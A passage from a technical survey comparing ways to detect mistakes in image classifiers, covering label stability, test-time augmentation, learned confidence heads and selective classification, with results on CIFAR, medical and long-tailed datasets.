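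The theorem compares stability with the best possible use of all the logits, which nobody knows exactly. Plain confidence may fall short of that, so a stability test could beat plain confidence without contradicting the theorem. In these experiments, adding label stability to a statistical model that already used confidence and margin raised AUROC by only 0.001.

For designed perturbations, Ngnawé and colleagues prove that a threshold on the margin can perfectly separate vulnerable images from robust ones at every perturbation size if and only if ranking the images by margin gives the same order as ranking them by distance from the decision boundary. Most adversarially trained networks come fairly close to meeting this condition, as their rank correlations showed.

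Earlier evidence is more mixed. Bahat and Shakhnarovich (2018), in *Confidence from Invariance to Image Transformations*, measured how much a network's probabilities changed when they mirrored, blurred or recoloured STL-10 photographs. The change under mirroring detected errors with an AUROC of 0.809, against 0.807 for plain confidence, and the other four alterations did worse. But when they trained a small detector on the network's logits, including all the altered copies alongside the original image raised the AUROC from 0.813 to 0.846 on STL-10 and from 0.848 to 0.864 on CIFAR-100.

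The altered copies therefore gave this detector some information that the original logits did not. The detector received the leading logits from every copy, which carry much more information than a count of flips, and it was trained on labelled examples of right and wrong predictions. Mirroring is also a larger change than any of the six in Kalita and Singh.

*GIT* (Lust and Condurache, 2023) trained a detector that combines filtered copies of an image with measurements from inside the network. It detected errors on CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of 0.894, compared with 0.803 for the best of three other detectors. The paper did not compare it with the classifier's confidence alone, so it is unclear whether the filtered copies justify the extra computation.

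### Averaging predictions over altered copies

Instead of counting flips, one can average the probabilities that a network gives to several versions of an image. This is called test-time augmentation. Bahat and Shakhnarovich (2020), in *Classification Confidence Estimation with Test-Time Data-Augmentation*, use the average as the confidence in the original prediction:

confidence = (1/M) × Σ over M versions of p(originally predicted class | version)

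Suppose the network labels two photographs "cow", each with confidence 0.90. Three altered copies of the first give cow probabilities of 0.92, 0.88 and 0.90, so the average over all four versions is still 0.90. Copies of the second give 0.88, 0.50 and 0.60, which lowers its average to 0.72. If "cow" remained the predicted class in every copy, both photographs would have perfect label stability, but the second would still have the lower average. Across five image collections, including ImageNet, averaging in this way detected errors better than confidence on the original image alone.

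Kalita and Singh obtained a similar result on one group of networks, those trained fully on CIFAR-10. Averaging over mirrored and slightly shifted copies gave an AUROC of 0.939, against 0.920 for plain confidence. No other score based on altered copies beat plain confidence on clean images. On the thirteen mixed designs, averaging and plain confidence tied at 0.865.

They suggest that averaging gives a better estimate of the probabilities, while counting disagreements gives only a noisier version of the same information. Alternatively, mirroring and shifting may move right and wrong predictions differently, in which case the redundancy condition fails for these changes. The experiment with margin groups cannot rule this out because it covered only the six mild changes.

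Averaging a network's outputs over altered versions of the same input can improve calibration without improving the ranking of cases. In *Improving Calibration of Black-Box Radiology AI Using Test-Time Augmentation*, Le, Paschali and colleagues (2026) made 18 altered versions of each CT scan and treated the network as a commercial product whose users see only its output probabilities. A simple average lowered the calibration error from 0.239 to 0.161 for blood clots in the lungs, but raised it slightly, from 0.051 to 0.058, for bleeding inside the skull. A weighted average, fitted on about 2,000 labelled scans per task, lowered the error to 0.109 for clots and 0.029 for bleeding.

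Averaging did not make the networks better at telling patients with the condition from those without it. For blood clots, the AUROC was 0.651 without averaging and 0.635 with one of the weighted methods. When Le and colleagues took the highest probability from any version instead of the average, the calibration error rose to 0.336 for clots and 0.229 for bleeding.

Averaging predictions over altered copies of an image can also greatly reduce accuracy. Medeiros (2026), in *I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better*, tested four kinds of classifier on three sets of medical images only 28 pixels wide. Accuracy fell in 11 of the 12 combinations. In the worst case, a ResNet-18's accuracy on images of bowel tissue dropped from 87.0 to 55.4 percent with 50 altered copies. The networks were trained only on unaltered images, and the average left out the original image. Medeiros attributes most of the loss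 to this mismatch, and at such a low resolution even a small rotation changes many pixels.

The exception was the same design on the DermaMNIST skin images, where accuracy rose by 1.6 points and ECE fell from 0.196 to 0.039. For a smaller network on blood cells, ECE rose from 0.011 to 0.136.

Shanmugam, Blalock and colleagues (2020) found in *Better Aggregation in Test-Time Augmentation* that averaging predictions over altered copies of an input can make many right predictions wrong even when it raises overall accuracy. A user can avoid this risk by keeping the original prediction and taking only the confidence from the average.

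### Noisy and attacked images

The redundancy condition should fail when something has distorted the original logits. For example, noise can cause a classifier to assign an image to the wrong class with high confidence. Blurring the image removes some of the noise, so a prediction caused by the noise is more likely to change than one based on the object itself. Right and wrong predictions with the same logits then respond differently to blurring.

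Kalita and Singh checked this on a standard set of CIFAR-10 images with 19 kinds of corruption. Across all 19, the stability score did slightly worse than confidence (0.828 against 0.835). On the four kinds of noise, where the networks were overconfident by 0.38 on average, the stability score beat the margin by 0.05 to 0.11. A score based on blurring alone did best on these four, with an AUROC of 0.878 against 0.753 for the margin.

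A developer can use this advantage only if they know in advance what kind of corruption to expect. Kalita and Singh fitted a statistical model that combined stability with confidence. Including stability raised the model's AUROC by 0.13 when they fitted it on labelled examples of the same noise. The gain was 0.067 when the training data included other kinds of noise, 0.009 when they fitted the model on clean images, and 0.002 when they fitted it on blur, weather and other corruptions without noise. Making the six changes stronger did not help. On clean images, the strongest setting lowered the stability score's AUROC from 0.903 to 0.755.

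Attacks are designed to distort the logits. The next table shows how well three scores separated clean images from images altered by PGD, at three limits on how much each pixel could change. The score in the last column uses the distance an image's features (the inputs to the final layer) move under the six mild changes.

| Limit (of 255 brightness steps) | Confidence | Stability score | Movement of features |
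|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.370 | 0.829 | 0.914 |
| 4 | 0.105 | 0.800 | 0.936 |
| 8 | 0.023 | 0.726 | 0.888 |

An AUROC below 0.5 means the attacked images usually had the higher confidence. At the largest limit this happened in almost 98 percent of pairs, so a detector that flagged unusually high confidence would reach an AUROC of 0.977 and beat both other scores. At the smallest limit it would reach only 0.63, far below the stability score. It would also flag the network's best predictions on clean images and miss attacks that leave confidence low.

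Checking stability helps most when an attack raises the network's confidence in the wrong answer. *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues, 2025) reports an independent comparison on CIFAR-100 between confidence and feature squeezing, an older method that compares a network's output on an image with its output on filtered copies. On clean images, feature squeezing found errors slightly less well than confidence did, with AUROCs of 0.85 and 0.87 for a convolutional network and 0.86 and 0.90 for a vision transformer. It was far better against PGD, with an AUROC of 0.91 on the convolutional network compared with 0.50 for confidence. The two methods were nearly equal (0.97 and 0.96) against the Carlini-Wagner attack, which, as Capelli and colleagues configured it, produced wrong answers with low confidence.

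An attacker who knows about the stability test can search for wrong answers that also survive the six changes. Kalita and Singh simulated this at a limit of 4 brightness steps. An attack designed without regard to the test changed 98 percent of predictions, and the stability score detected it with an AUROC of 0.81. When the attack gave some weight to stability, it still changed 70 percent of predictions, and the AUROC fell to 0.67. With a heavy weight, the AUROC fell to 0.09, but the attack changed only 6 percent of predictions. Kalita and Singh conclude that an attacker can rarely fool the network with an answer that is also stable. The result for the middle setting is less reassuring, and they did not try stronger attacks of this kind.

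### The no-flip certificate

Kalita and Singh's certificate guarantees stability from the margin of the new image alone. A small case shows where the guarantee comes from.

For each of 19 unlabelled images, we multiply the length of the largest logit change under the six changes by √2. By the flip inequality, an image can flip only if its margin is no larger than this value. We use the 18th smallest of the 19 values as the threshold, say 4.0. A new image then receives a certificate if its margin is 5, but not if it is 3.

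If the new image comes from the same source as the other 19, its value is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined order. It exceeds the threshold only in one of the top two places, so the probability is 2/20, or 10 percent. A certified image can flip only in that case. In general, for n images and an allowed rate β, the threshold is the value at position (n + 1) × (1 − β), rounded up.

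The guarantee limits the share of all images that are both certified and flipped, so it is weak when few images are certified. For the convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, only 1.2 percent of images received a certificate, so an allowed rate of 5 percent would have held even if every one of them had flipped. Across all 84 evaluations at that rate, however, fewer than one certified image in a thousand flipped. The share of images certified varied widely, reaching 63.5 percent for vision transformers on STL-10.

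Certified predictions were right 98.9 percent of the time, compared with 82.6 percent for the rest, because the certificate selects predictions with large margins, which are usually right. It does not guarantee that a prediction is correct. In the earlier wildlife example, the network labelled 60 bobcats "cow" with a margin of 5.06, and a threshold of 4.0 would certify all 60 errors.

### Stable mistakes on retinal images

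Kalita and Singh found many such mistakes in the retinal scans. A frozen ResNet-18 was right on 62.9 percent of them, but its mean stability score was 0.930. They track the difference between these two numbers, here 0.301. Since accuracy is one minus the error rate, the difference can also be written as

mean stability − accuracy = error rate − mean instability

where instability is one minus the stability score. This network had an error rate of 0.371 and a mean instability of 0.070, so most of its errors must have been fairly stable. For frozen convolutional networks on the three other datasets, the gap was never above 0.070.

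One possible cause of the gap was the frozen layers, which had learned from everyday photographs and might respond to retinal scans in a steady but unhelpful way. However, a ResNet-18 trained only on retinal scans still had a gap of 0.206. When Kalita and Singh stopped its training once it was about as accurate as the frozen network, its gap was 0.331, slightly larger than the frozen network's.

The difference in class frequencies between the training and test data explained more. In the training data, 47 percent of scans were normal and 8 percent showed drusen (deposits under the retina), while the test set had equal numbers of all four classes. The frozen ResNet-18 recognised 12 percent of the drusen scans, and its wrong answers on them were as stable as its other predictions. On a validation set with the same class mix as the training data, the gap nearly vanished for networks with all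 layers retrained, but frozen networks kept a gap of about 0.10 to 0.13.

Kalita and Singh then applied prior correction to the logits they had saved from 33 evaluations. Average recall for drusen, the share of drusen scans that the networks labelled correctly, rose from 14 to 53 percent. The average gap fell from 0.264 to 0.162, or by about 40 percent. This correction used the true class mix of the test set, which a clinic would seldom know. With a mix estimated from the unlabelled test scans, the gap fell only to 0.224, or by 15 percent.

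Part of the remaining gap may be unavoidable. If scans from two classes look alike at this resolution, a network will get some of them wrong however stable its answers are.

### An experiment with two artificially rare classes

The retinal classes differ in difficulty as well as frequency, so Kalita and Singh also made two CIFAR-10 classes rare on purpose. They removed most of the bird and cat images from the training set, trained only the final layer of a ResNet-18 on the remaining images, and tested it on the usual balanced test set. The gap in the table is again mean stability minus accuracy, over all ten classes.

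| Bird and cat images kept | Recall, birds and cats | Label stability, birds and cats | Accuracy, all classes | Gap | Gap after prior correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.863 | 0.060 | 0.060 |
| 10% | 0.48 | 0.81 | 0.821 | 0.101 | 0.070 |
| 2% | 0.09 | 0.82 | 0.749 | 0.175 | 0.083 |

With 2 percent of their images, or 100 per class, birds and cats went from mostly recognised to almost never recognised, but their label stability hardly changed. Even if every right answer on them had been perfectly stable, the wrong answers would still have had an average label stability of about 0.80, so only about one of the six changes flipped the label of a typical mistake.

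Bayes' rule suggests why, since cutting a class to a fiftieth of its size should lower its logit by ln 50, or 3.9, relative to the classes that keep all their images. If the logit for "bird" was 2 above the logit for "airplane" on a photograph of a bird, it would be 1.9 below after the bird images were cut. The answer would go from right to wrong, but the margin would be nearly the same size, and so would the input change needed to flip the answer. The recall figures fit this account, since they imply that accuracy on the eight other classes rose slightly, from about 89 to 91 percent. Prior correction also removed 80 percent of the increase in the gap.

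A stability test is a poor way to find mistakes of this kind. A reviewer who rechecked only the unstable predictions would overlook many of the missed birds and cats. Checking the class frequencies in the training data would have revealed the problem.

Stability did fall on rare classes in another long-tailed experiment. In *Self-Supervised Aggregation of Diverse Experts for Test-Agnostic Long-Tailed Recognition*, Zhang, Hooi and colleagues (2021) compared a network's predictions for two randomly altered versions of each ImageNet-LT image. With ordinary training, the average similarity was 0.60 for classes with over 100 training images and 0.43 for classes with under 20. Accuracy fell much more steeply, from 68 to 14 percent in an ordinarily trained network. The alterations were stronger than Kalita and Singh's, which may be why the drop in stability was easier to see.

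The same study trained a second classifier to favour rare classes, and its predictions were more stable on those classes than on common ones. Zhang and colleagues use this to combine classifiers when the class mix of the test data is unknown, weighting them to make predictions on the unlabelled test images as stable as possible. Stability can help show which classifier suits a dataset even if it is a poor guide to individual mistakes.

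The experiment with birds and cats is small, covering two classes, one network with frozen main layers, and images 32 pixels wide. Networks trained from scratch on long-tailed data learn poorer features for their rare classes, which might make their mistakes less stable. Kalita and Singh also grouped the images by true class, which a user does not know. They did not report whether stability separates correct predictions from mistakes among the images that a network labels "bird", so stability could still help users check the few rare-class predictions a network makes.

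## Networks trained to report their own confidence

A network can be trained to estimate, from the original image alone, whether its own prediction is right. This takes less computation than a stability test, which has to alter the image and run the network on it several times. Several networks trained this way outperformed plain confidence in the papers that introduced them, but independent comparisons have found little or no general advantage. The few results for rare classes are not encouraging.

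### Why a separate output might help

An ordinary classifier uses the same logits to choose a class and to set its confidence. Training keeps enlarging those logits even after the network classifies every training image correctly, which distorts the confidence. The logits also leave out much of what the network has computed. On CIFAR-10, for example, a ResNet-18 computes 512 features for each image and then reduces them to ten logits.

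Suppose a sharp and a blurred photograph get identical logits, but the network is wrong much more often on blurred ones. Any confidence score computed from the logits alone will be the same for both photographs. A confidence head, an extra output trained to estimate whether the prediction is right, can give the blurred one a lower score if the network's features still show the blur.

Training a network to report its own confidence is difficult because training images come with a correct class but not a correct confidence. The designs differ mainly in what they use in place of a confidence label.

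### Hints at a price

In *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, DeVries and Taylor (2018) compare their method to an exam in which students can ask for hints but lose marks for each one. A good student asks only when unsure, so the number of hints shows how confident the student was.

The network has two outputs that read the same features. One gives the usual class probabilities p, and the other gives a number c between 0 and 1. During training, the method mixes the prediction with the correct answer y, which is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others:

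mixed prediction = c × p + (1 − c) × y

If c is 1, the network gets no help. If c is 0, it gets the full answer. To make hints costly, the loss includes a penalty that grows as c falls:

loss = −ln(c × p(true class) + 1 − c) − λ × ln c

The table shows the loss for λ = 0.5.

| Probability of the true class | Loss at c = 1 | Loss at c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1.61 | 0.86 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.37 |

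In the first row, the hint raises the probability of the true class from 0.20 to 0.60, which reduces the classification loss by more than the penalty of 0.35. In the second, the hint barely reduces the classification loss, and the penalty still applies. The network can therefore lower its total loss by learning to recognise the images it classifies badly.

Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives the best c for a single image:

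c = λ / [(1 + λ) × (1 − p(true class))], or 1 if this is larger than 1

When the network gives the true class a probability of 0.20, the confidence c that minimizes the training loss is 0.42 with λ = 0.5 but only 0.11 with λ = 0.1. Because c depends on λ, the weight of the penalty for hints, it is not an estimate of the probability of being right. It can rank predictions, but a user who wants calibrated confidence has to rescale it first.

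The penalty keeps c from dropping to 0 everywhere, but DeVries and Taylor often saw c rise to 1 for every image as training went on, because hints no longer reduced the loss enough to offset the penalty. They prevented this with a budget β for the average of −ln c. After each update, the method raises λ if the average is above β and lowers it if the average is below β. Their budget of 0.3 corresponds to a typical c of about exp(−0.3), or 0.74.

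Hints can also reduce how much the network learns from hard images. When the true class has a probability of 0.20 and the confidence c is 0.5, the loss gradient for that probability is only a sixth of what it would be without a hint. The method therefore gives hints on only half of each training batch.

At test time the network receives no hints, predicts with p and reports c. DeVries and Taylor used c mainly to detect images unlike the training data. For a 13-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, c separated test images from photographs in other datasets with an AUROC of 0.971, compared with 0.939 for plain confidence. For two other network designs, the AUROC rose from 0.929 to 0.957 and from 0.941 to 0.953. Classification accuracy hardly changed.

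The researchers also improved the detection of unfamiliar images by altering each image slightly in the direction that raised the network's confidence, c, the most. This raised c more for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones, and increased the AUROC for the three networks to 0.980, 0.962 and 0.970. The change in c therefore helped to identify unfamiliar images rather than mistakes on ordinary ones. The researchers chose the size of the alteration using 1,000 images from each unfamiliar dataset, which a developer would not normally have.

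### Predicting the probability of the true class

Plain confidence is the largest probability the network gives to any class, so it can be high even when the answer is wrong. In *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019) propose using the probability the network gives to the true class as the target instead.

Suppose a network gives probabilities of 0.6 for cow, 0.3 for deer and 0.1 for bobcat. Its confidence is 0.6 whatever the animal is. The true-class probability is 0.6 if the animal is a cow, 0.3 if it is a deer and 0.1 if it is a bobcat, so it is lower when the prediction is wrong.

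If a network gives the true class a probability above 1/2, no other class can have more, so the prediction is right. If it gives the true class less than 1/K, where K is the number of classes, some other class must have more, so the prediction is wrong. Between these values, the prediction can be right or wrong. With three classes, for example, a true-class probability of 0.4 makes the prediction right if the other two classes have 0.3 each, but wrong if one of them has 0.6. Corbière and colleagues found very little overlap between the true-class probabilities of right and wrong predictions on CIFAR-10, probably because overconfident networks rarely give the true class a middling probability.

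Nobody knows the true class at test time, so a second network, ConfidNet, learns to predict this probability. The steps are as follows:

1. Train the classifier in the ordinary way and freeze it.
2. Attach five new layers to its features. For each training image, penalise the squared difference between their output and the true-class probability.
3. Copy the layers that compute the features and fine-tune the copy for this task only.

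The classifier's predictions never change. At test time, the classifier gives the answer and ConfidNet gives the confidence.

The near-perfect separation of the target does not carry over to its estimate. With a squared penalty, the best ConfidNet can do is learn the average target over images that look alike:

average target = Σ over classes k of P(k | image) × p(k)

ConfidNet is trained to predict the probability that a classifier gives to the true class. For a given image, the expected value of that probability is the sum of P(k)p(k) over all classes k, where P(k) is the real chance of class k and p(k) is the classifier's estimate. If the classifier's estimates are exactly right, this equals the sum of p(k)², which can be calculated from the softmax outputs without ConfidNet. With two classes, that sum also ranks images in the same order as the highest softmax probability, so ConfidNet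 can't improve the ranking in that case.

ConfidNet can help when errors in the softmax confidence are predictable from the network's features. Suppose a two-class network gives "cow" a probability of 0.95 on both sharp and blurred photographs, but is right on 99 percent of the sharp ones and 60 percent of the blurred ones. ConfidNet's training target is the probability the network gave to the true class, which averages 0.94 for the sharp photographs and 0.59 for the blurred ones. ConfidNet can therefore separate the two groups even though their softmax confidence is the same.

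The measured gains were mostly small. The last two columns of the table show how many wrong answers a user would still accept with a threshold that accepts 95 percent of right answers.

| Dataset | AUROC, plain confidence | AUROC, ConfidNet | Mistakes accepted, plain confidence | Mistakes accepted, ConfidNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.971 | 0.978 | 14.9% | 11.8% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.932 | 0.934 | 31.3% | 28.6% |
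| CIFAR-10 | 0.915 | 0.921 | 47.5% | 44.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.857 | 0.863 | 67.9% | 63.0% |

A simpler target for training the confidence network is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, but on CIFAR-10 it worked less well than the true-class probability. Corbière and colleagues suggest that the probability gives more detail about each image, which matters when there are few mistakes to learn from. For example, the simpler target is 0 for both a narrow miss with a true-class probability of 0.45 and a complete miss with a probability of 0.01.

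### Learning which images to reject

In selective prediction, a classifier may decline to answer. Coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and the aim is to make few mistakes on those. A common measure is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which averages the error rate on answered inputs over all levels of coverage. Suppose a classifier makes four predictions, one of them wrong, and we add them from most to least confident. If the wrong prediction has the lowest confidence, the error rates after one, two, three and four predictions are 0, 0, 0 and 1/4, which average 0.06. If it has the highest confidence, they are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, which average 0.52. Unlike AUROC, AURC also improves when the classifier makes fewer mistakes.

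*SelectiveNet* (2019) trains the classifier and the rejection rule together for a coverage that the developer chooses in advance. A selection head gives each image a score g between 0 and 1, and the network answers only if g exceeds 0.5. The main part of the loss is

(Σ g × loss) / (Σ g) + λ × max(0, target coverage − average g)²

The first term is the average loss on the selected images, and the second penalises selecting too few. If four images have losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 2.0, selecting all of them gives an average of 0.60. Rejecting the last one lowers the average to 0.13 and the coverage to 0.75. This is better if the target coverage is 0.75. If the target is 1 and λ is 10, selecting all four is better, because rejecting one adds a penalty of 0.63, which is more than the 0.47 reduction in average loss.

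An image with g close to 0 contributes almost nothing to this loss, so the prediction head stops learning from it. An auxiliary head therefore learns the same task from all images. *Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss* (2026) explains that this keeps the shared layers from overfitting to the selected images. The auxiliary head improves the features but does not make the final predictions.

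Deep Gamblers, another method from 2019, adds an "abstain" class to the softmax. Probability placed on this class earns partial credit, set by the developer, whatever the true class is. The probability of abstaining then serves as the rejection score.

*Self-Adaptive Training* (2020) collects the results reported for CIFAR-10. With 5 percent of images rejected (95 percent coverage), the error rate was 4.55 percent with plain confidence, 4.16 percent with SelectiveNet and 3.49 percent with Deep Gamblers. But Deep Gamblers also had a lower error rate than the plain network when both classified every image, 6.12 percent compared with 6.79 percent. Much of its advantage may therefore come from better classification rather than better choices about which images to reject.

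### Ranking images by their training history

Moon, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Confidence-Aware Learning for Deep Neural Networks*, keep the softmax without adding an extra output and use the network's training history to train it to rank images better by confidence. Training passes over each image hundreds of times, and the method records the share r of passes on which the network classified the image correctly. Easy images have a high r because the network learns them early and rarely forgets them.

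For two images with r(1) > r(2), the correctness ranking loss is

max(0, [r(1) − r(2)] − [confidence(1) − confidence(2)])

Suppose the network was right about one image on 90 percent of passes and about another on 40 percent. The method penalizes the network if their confidences differ by less than 0.50. If they are 0.95 and 0.80, the loss is 0.50 − 0.15 = 0.35, and training pushes them further apart. The method adds this loss to ordinary cross-entropy, and to save time it compares each image only with the next one in the batch. At test time the user reads the largest softmax output as usual.

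Moon and colleagues tested three network designs on three datasets. The ranking loss lowered AURC in all nine combinations, and in six it also beat every competing method in their main table, including some that average 50 passes through the network. For a DenseNet on CIFAR-100, accuracy rose from 75.4 to 76.8 percent, AURC fell from 0.072 to 0.062, and ECE fell from 0.127 to 0.086. Because accuracy also improved, better ranking explains only part of the drop in AURC.

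The training history is useful for large networks because the mistakes made during training show which images were hard, even when the final network classifies every training image correctly.

### Lowering confidence as the perturbation grows

Ordinary adversarial training teaches a network to classify attacked images correctly. Stutz, Hein and Schiele instead train it to be less confident on those images (*Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, 2019). A user can then reject attacked images because the network's confidence is low, even if the attack has changed the predicted class.

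For each training image, the method searches for a perturbation that gives a wrong class the highest possible confidence. It then trains the network towards a mixture of the correct answer and equal probabilities for all K classes:

target for the correct class = w + (1 − w)/K

target for each other class = (1 − w)/K

The weight w depends on the size of the perturbation compared with the training limit ε:

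w = (1 − size/ε)^ρ, or 0 if the size exceeds ε

With ten classes and ρ = 10, the target falls quickly:

| Size of the perturbation | Target for the correct class |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| ε/8 | 0.34 |
| ε/4 | 0.15 |
| ε/2 | 0.10 |
| ε | 0.10 |

The method also trains on unaltered images with their usual labels, so that confidence stays high without an attack.

Training a network to be unsure at distance ε is done in the hope of protecting it against attacks it has not met in training. Ordinary adversarial training gives no reason to expect the right answer beyond ε. A network that has learned to be unsure at ε might stay unsure at larger distances, since low confidence is a simpler pattern to extrapolate than a correct label. By Hein and colleagues' theorem, this extrapolation must fail for ReLU networks at some distance in almost every direction, though that distance may be beyond the reach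 of any real image.

This design deliberately separates sensitivity from confidence, so predictions may flip as easily as before. Robust accuracy ignores confidence and can therefore look poor. A fair test counts an attack as successful only if the wrong answer also passes the confidence threshold. However, an attacker who only wants the system to reject good images can do so with a small perturbation, because the training lowers confidence on all attacked images, including those the network still classifies correctly.

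The target depends only on the perturbation, not on class sizes, so it does not lower confidence on an unaltered photograph of a bobcat that the network labels "cow".

### Independent comparisons

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth et al., 2022) compares three of the learned scores with plain confidence on six datasets. It uses AURC because a method that changes the classifier also changes which mistakes the score has to detect. A worse classifier may make mistakes that are easier to detect, and so get a better AUROC.

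The table shows AURC, the average error rate over all levels of coverage, as a percentage for convolutional networks tested on images similar to their training data. BREEDS is a regrouped version of ImageNet, CAMELYON contains microscope images of lymph nodes, and iWildCam contains wildlife photographs.

| Dataset | Plain confidence | ConfidNet | DeVries and Taylor | Deep Gamblers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
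| CIFAR-10 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| CIFAR-100 | 7.02 | 7.27 | 9.13 | 8.98 |
| SVHN | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| BREEDS | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.97 | 1.10 |
| CAMELYON | 1.01 | 0.50 | 3.38 | 0.41 |
| iWildCam | 6.23 | 14.30 | 9.58 | 10.10 |

All three learned scores were slightly better than softmax confidence on CIFAR-10. ConfidNet and Deep Gamblers were much better on CAMELYON, but Deep Gamblers was worse than softmax confidence on a shifted version of that dataset, with an AURC of 21.8 percent compared with 14.3 percent. On iWildCam, all three were far worse. Jaeger and colleagues conclude that no method they tested beats softmax confidence across a realistic range of conditions.

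On iWildCam, the network trained with the Deep Gamblers loss seems to have classified well, but its abstention score was a poor guide to its mistakes. Its AURC fell from 10.10 to 5.48 percent when its predictions were ranked by softmax confidence, averaged over 50 passes, instead of by that score.

Plain confidence can look worse than it is because computers store probabilities with limited precision. At the usual 32 bits, a confidence rounds to exactly 1 once the top logit leads by about 17, and all such predictions tie. For a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, plain confidence had an AUROC of 0.949 at 64 bits, 0.859 at 32 bits and 0.693 at 16 bits. A learned score could therefore appear better than plain confidence simply because it has fewer ties.

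This study did not include correctness ranking. Zhu and colleagues, who developed a competing method, name correctness ranking as one of only two methods they knew of that predicted failures better than plain confidence. The other was an earlier method of their own.

*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (Pugnana, Perini and colleagues, 2024) is the largest comparison, covering 18 methods on 44 datasets, 20 of images and 24 of tables such as credit records. It divides each method's error rate by that of always predicting the most common class. On datasets with more than two classes, plain confidence scored 0.127 at 70 percent coverage, and an average over several networks scored 0.117. The two weakest methods scored 0.217 and 0.256. Both set aside half of the training data for a separate model that estimates where the classifier goes wrong, which left the classifier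 less data to learn from.

The ensemble that averages softmax confidence ranked first at every coverage, but between 8 and 14 methods were statistically tied with the best. The extra complexity of the learned scores therefore brought no reliable gain, though the study does not show that every learned score is worse than plain confidence.

A learned head can still help show what a classifier's confidence misses. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) trained a ResNet-18 on 80 percent of the training images and a small head to predict its loss on the other 20 percent. If the head ranks images better than the softmax does, the features contain information about mistakes that the softmax does not use. The head consistently added little only when the classifier was an ensemble of five networks. The paper concludes that a classifier's ranking is essentially optimal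 when the head cannot improve on it. That seems too strong, because the head may also fail when it has too few training examples.

In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (November 2025), Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared 22 detection scores on four datasets of small images. They trained convolutional networks with ConfidNet, DeVries and Taylor's hints method, or Deep Gamblers, and repeated each setup five times. They then looked for groups of scores that were statistically indistinguishable from the best.

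Scores based on class probabilities, including plain confidence, did best at detecting mistakes on ordinary test images, along with the learned confidence heads. The learned heads did better here than in the 2022 study, but they only tied with the probability-based scores, and none of the four datasets resembles iWildCam. On images from unfamiliar datasets, which the hint method was designed to detect, the best scores used the raw logits or the geometry of the features.

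### Few mistakes to learn from on rare classes

A confidence head learns from the classifier's mistakes, but a large classifier makes few on its training images. Corbière and colleagues used a CIFAR-100 classifier that was right on 95.6 percent of its training images but only 66.0 percent of held-out ones, so their confidence head, ConfidNet, had few mistakes to learn from.

Training the head on held-out images does not give it many more mistakes to learn from. When 10 percent of CIFAR-100 is held out, the network misclassifies about 1,700 of those 5,000 images and about 2,000 of the other 45,000. Corbière and colleagues tried training on held-out images with six combinations of dataset and network, and measured how precisely ConfidNet picked out mistakes. The precision score rose only from 0.737 to 0.739 on CIFAR-100 and fell in the other five cases. For one network on handwritten digits,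 it dropped from 0.573 to 0.334, below the 0.377 of plain confidence.

A related problem arises in the hint method when the network gets every training image right. The budget still requires it to use some hints, so λ falls until using hints lowers the loss even on easy images. DeVries and Taylor saw such networks give low confidence to images they should have classified easily. They covered random parts of the training images so that the networks would make more mistakes.

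The shortage of mistakes to learn from should be worst on rare classes. If a network memorises all five training images of the smallest class in CIFAR-100-LT, it gives each a true-class probability near 1, and ConfidNet learns to assign high confidence to similar images, even if the classifier gets most new ones wrong. Holding out one of the five would provide at most one mistake and leave only four images for training. Correctness ranking is less affected because it also counts early mistakes on images that the network later memorised. But it compares images within a batch, and in Yuan's experiment with long-tailed training, about 94 percent of batches contained no image of the smallest class.

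A confidence head also depends on the class prior, so more data would not solve every problem. In the earlier wildlife example, one group of photographs contained 294 cows and 60 bobcats, and the network labelled them all "cow" with a confidence of 0.83. An ideal ConfidNet would give this group a score of 0.72, the average probability that the network assigned to the true class. In the balanced test, the same group contains 150 cows and 1,500 bobcats, so the average true-class probability drops to 0.23, while ConfidNet's score stays at 0.72.

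Prior correction changes the prediction for these photographs from "cow" to "bobcat", but the confidence head still scores "cow". To fix this, a developer would have to retrain the head on the corrected outputs, with images weighted to match the new class mix.

Few measurements by class are available to test this reasoning. The most direct come from Pugnana and colleagues, who examined seven two-class datasets in which the rare class makes up at most a quarter of the cases. They divided the rare class's share of accepted cases by its share of all cases, so a value of 1 means that the method accepts both classes at the same rate.

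At 70 percent coverage, the ratio of the rare class's acceptance rate to the overall acceptance rate was 0.375 for SelectiveNet and 0.413 for Deep Gamblers, the two lowest of the 18 methods. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 cases belong to the rare class. At a ratio of 0.375, a method that accepts 700 cases accepts only about 26 of the rare ones, so it rejects 74 percent of the rare cases and 25 percent of the common ones.

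Plain confidence probably has this problem too, since 11 of the 18 methods scored below 0.50. *AUC-based Selective Classification* (2022) had already found the same bias on nine datasets. SelectiveNet may be especially prone to it because of its loss function. Rejecting a small class with high losses reduces coverage only slightly, and the prediction head then stops learning from that class, which makes its images even more likely to be rejected.

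If a doctor reviews the rejected scans, a clinic may want the system to reject most of the rare cases. The danger is in the 26 rare cases that the system accepts, because it may confidently label many of them as the common class. The ratio does not show how many of those predictions are right. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) reports that rejection can widen the gap in accuracy between groups even when it raises overall accuracy.

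Two methods in the 2024 comparison kept the ratio close to 1, at 1.05 and 0.997. They reject cases whose rare-class score lies between two bounds, rather than all cases below one confidence threshold. The bounds are chosen so that rejection does not harm the ranking of rare cases above common ones. Both methods work only for two classes. Their results show that the bias comes from the rejection rule as well as the classifier.

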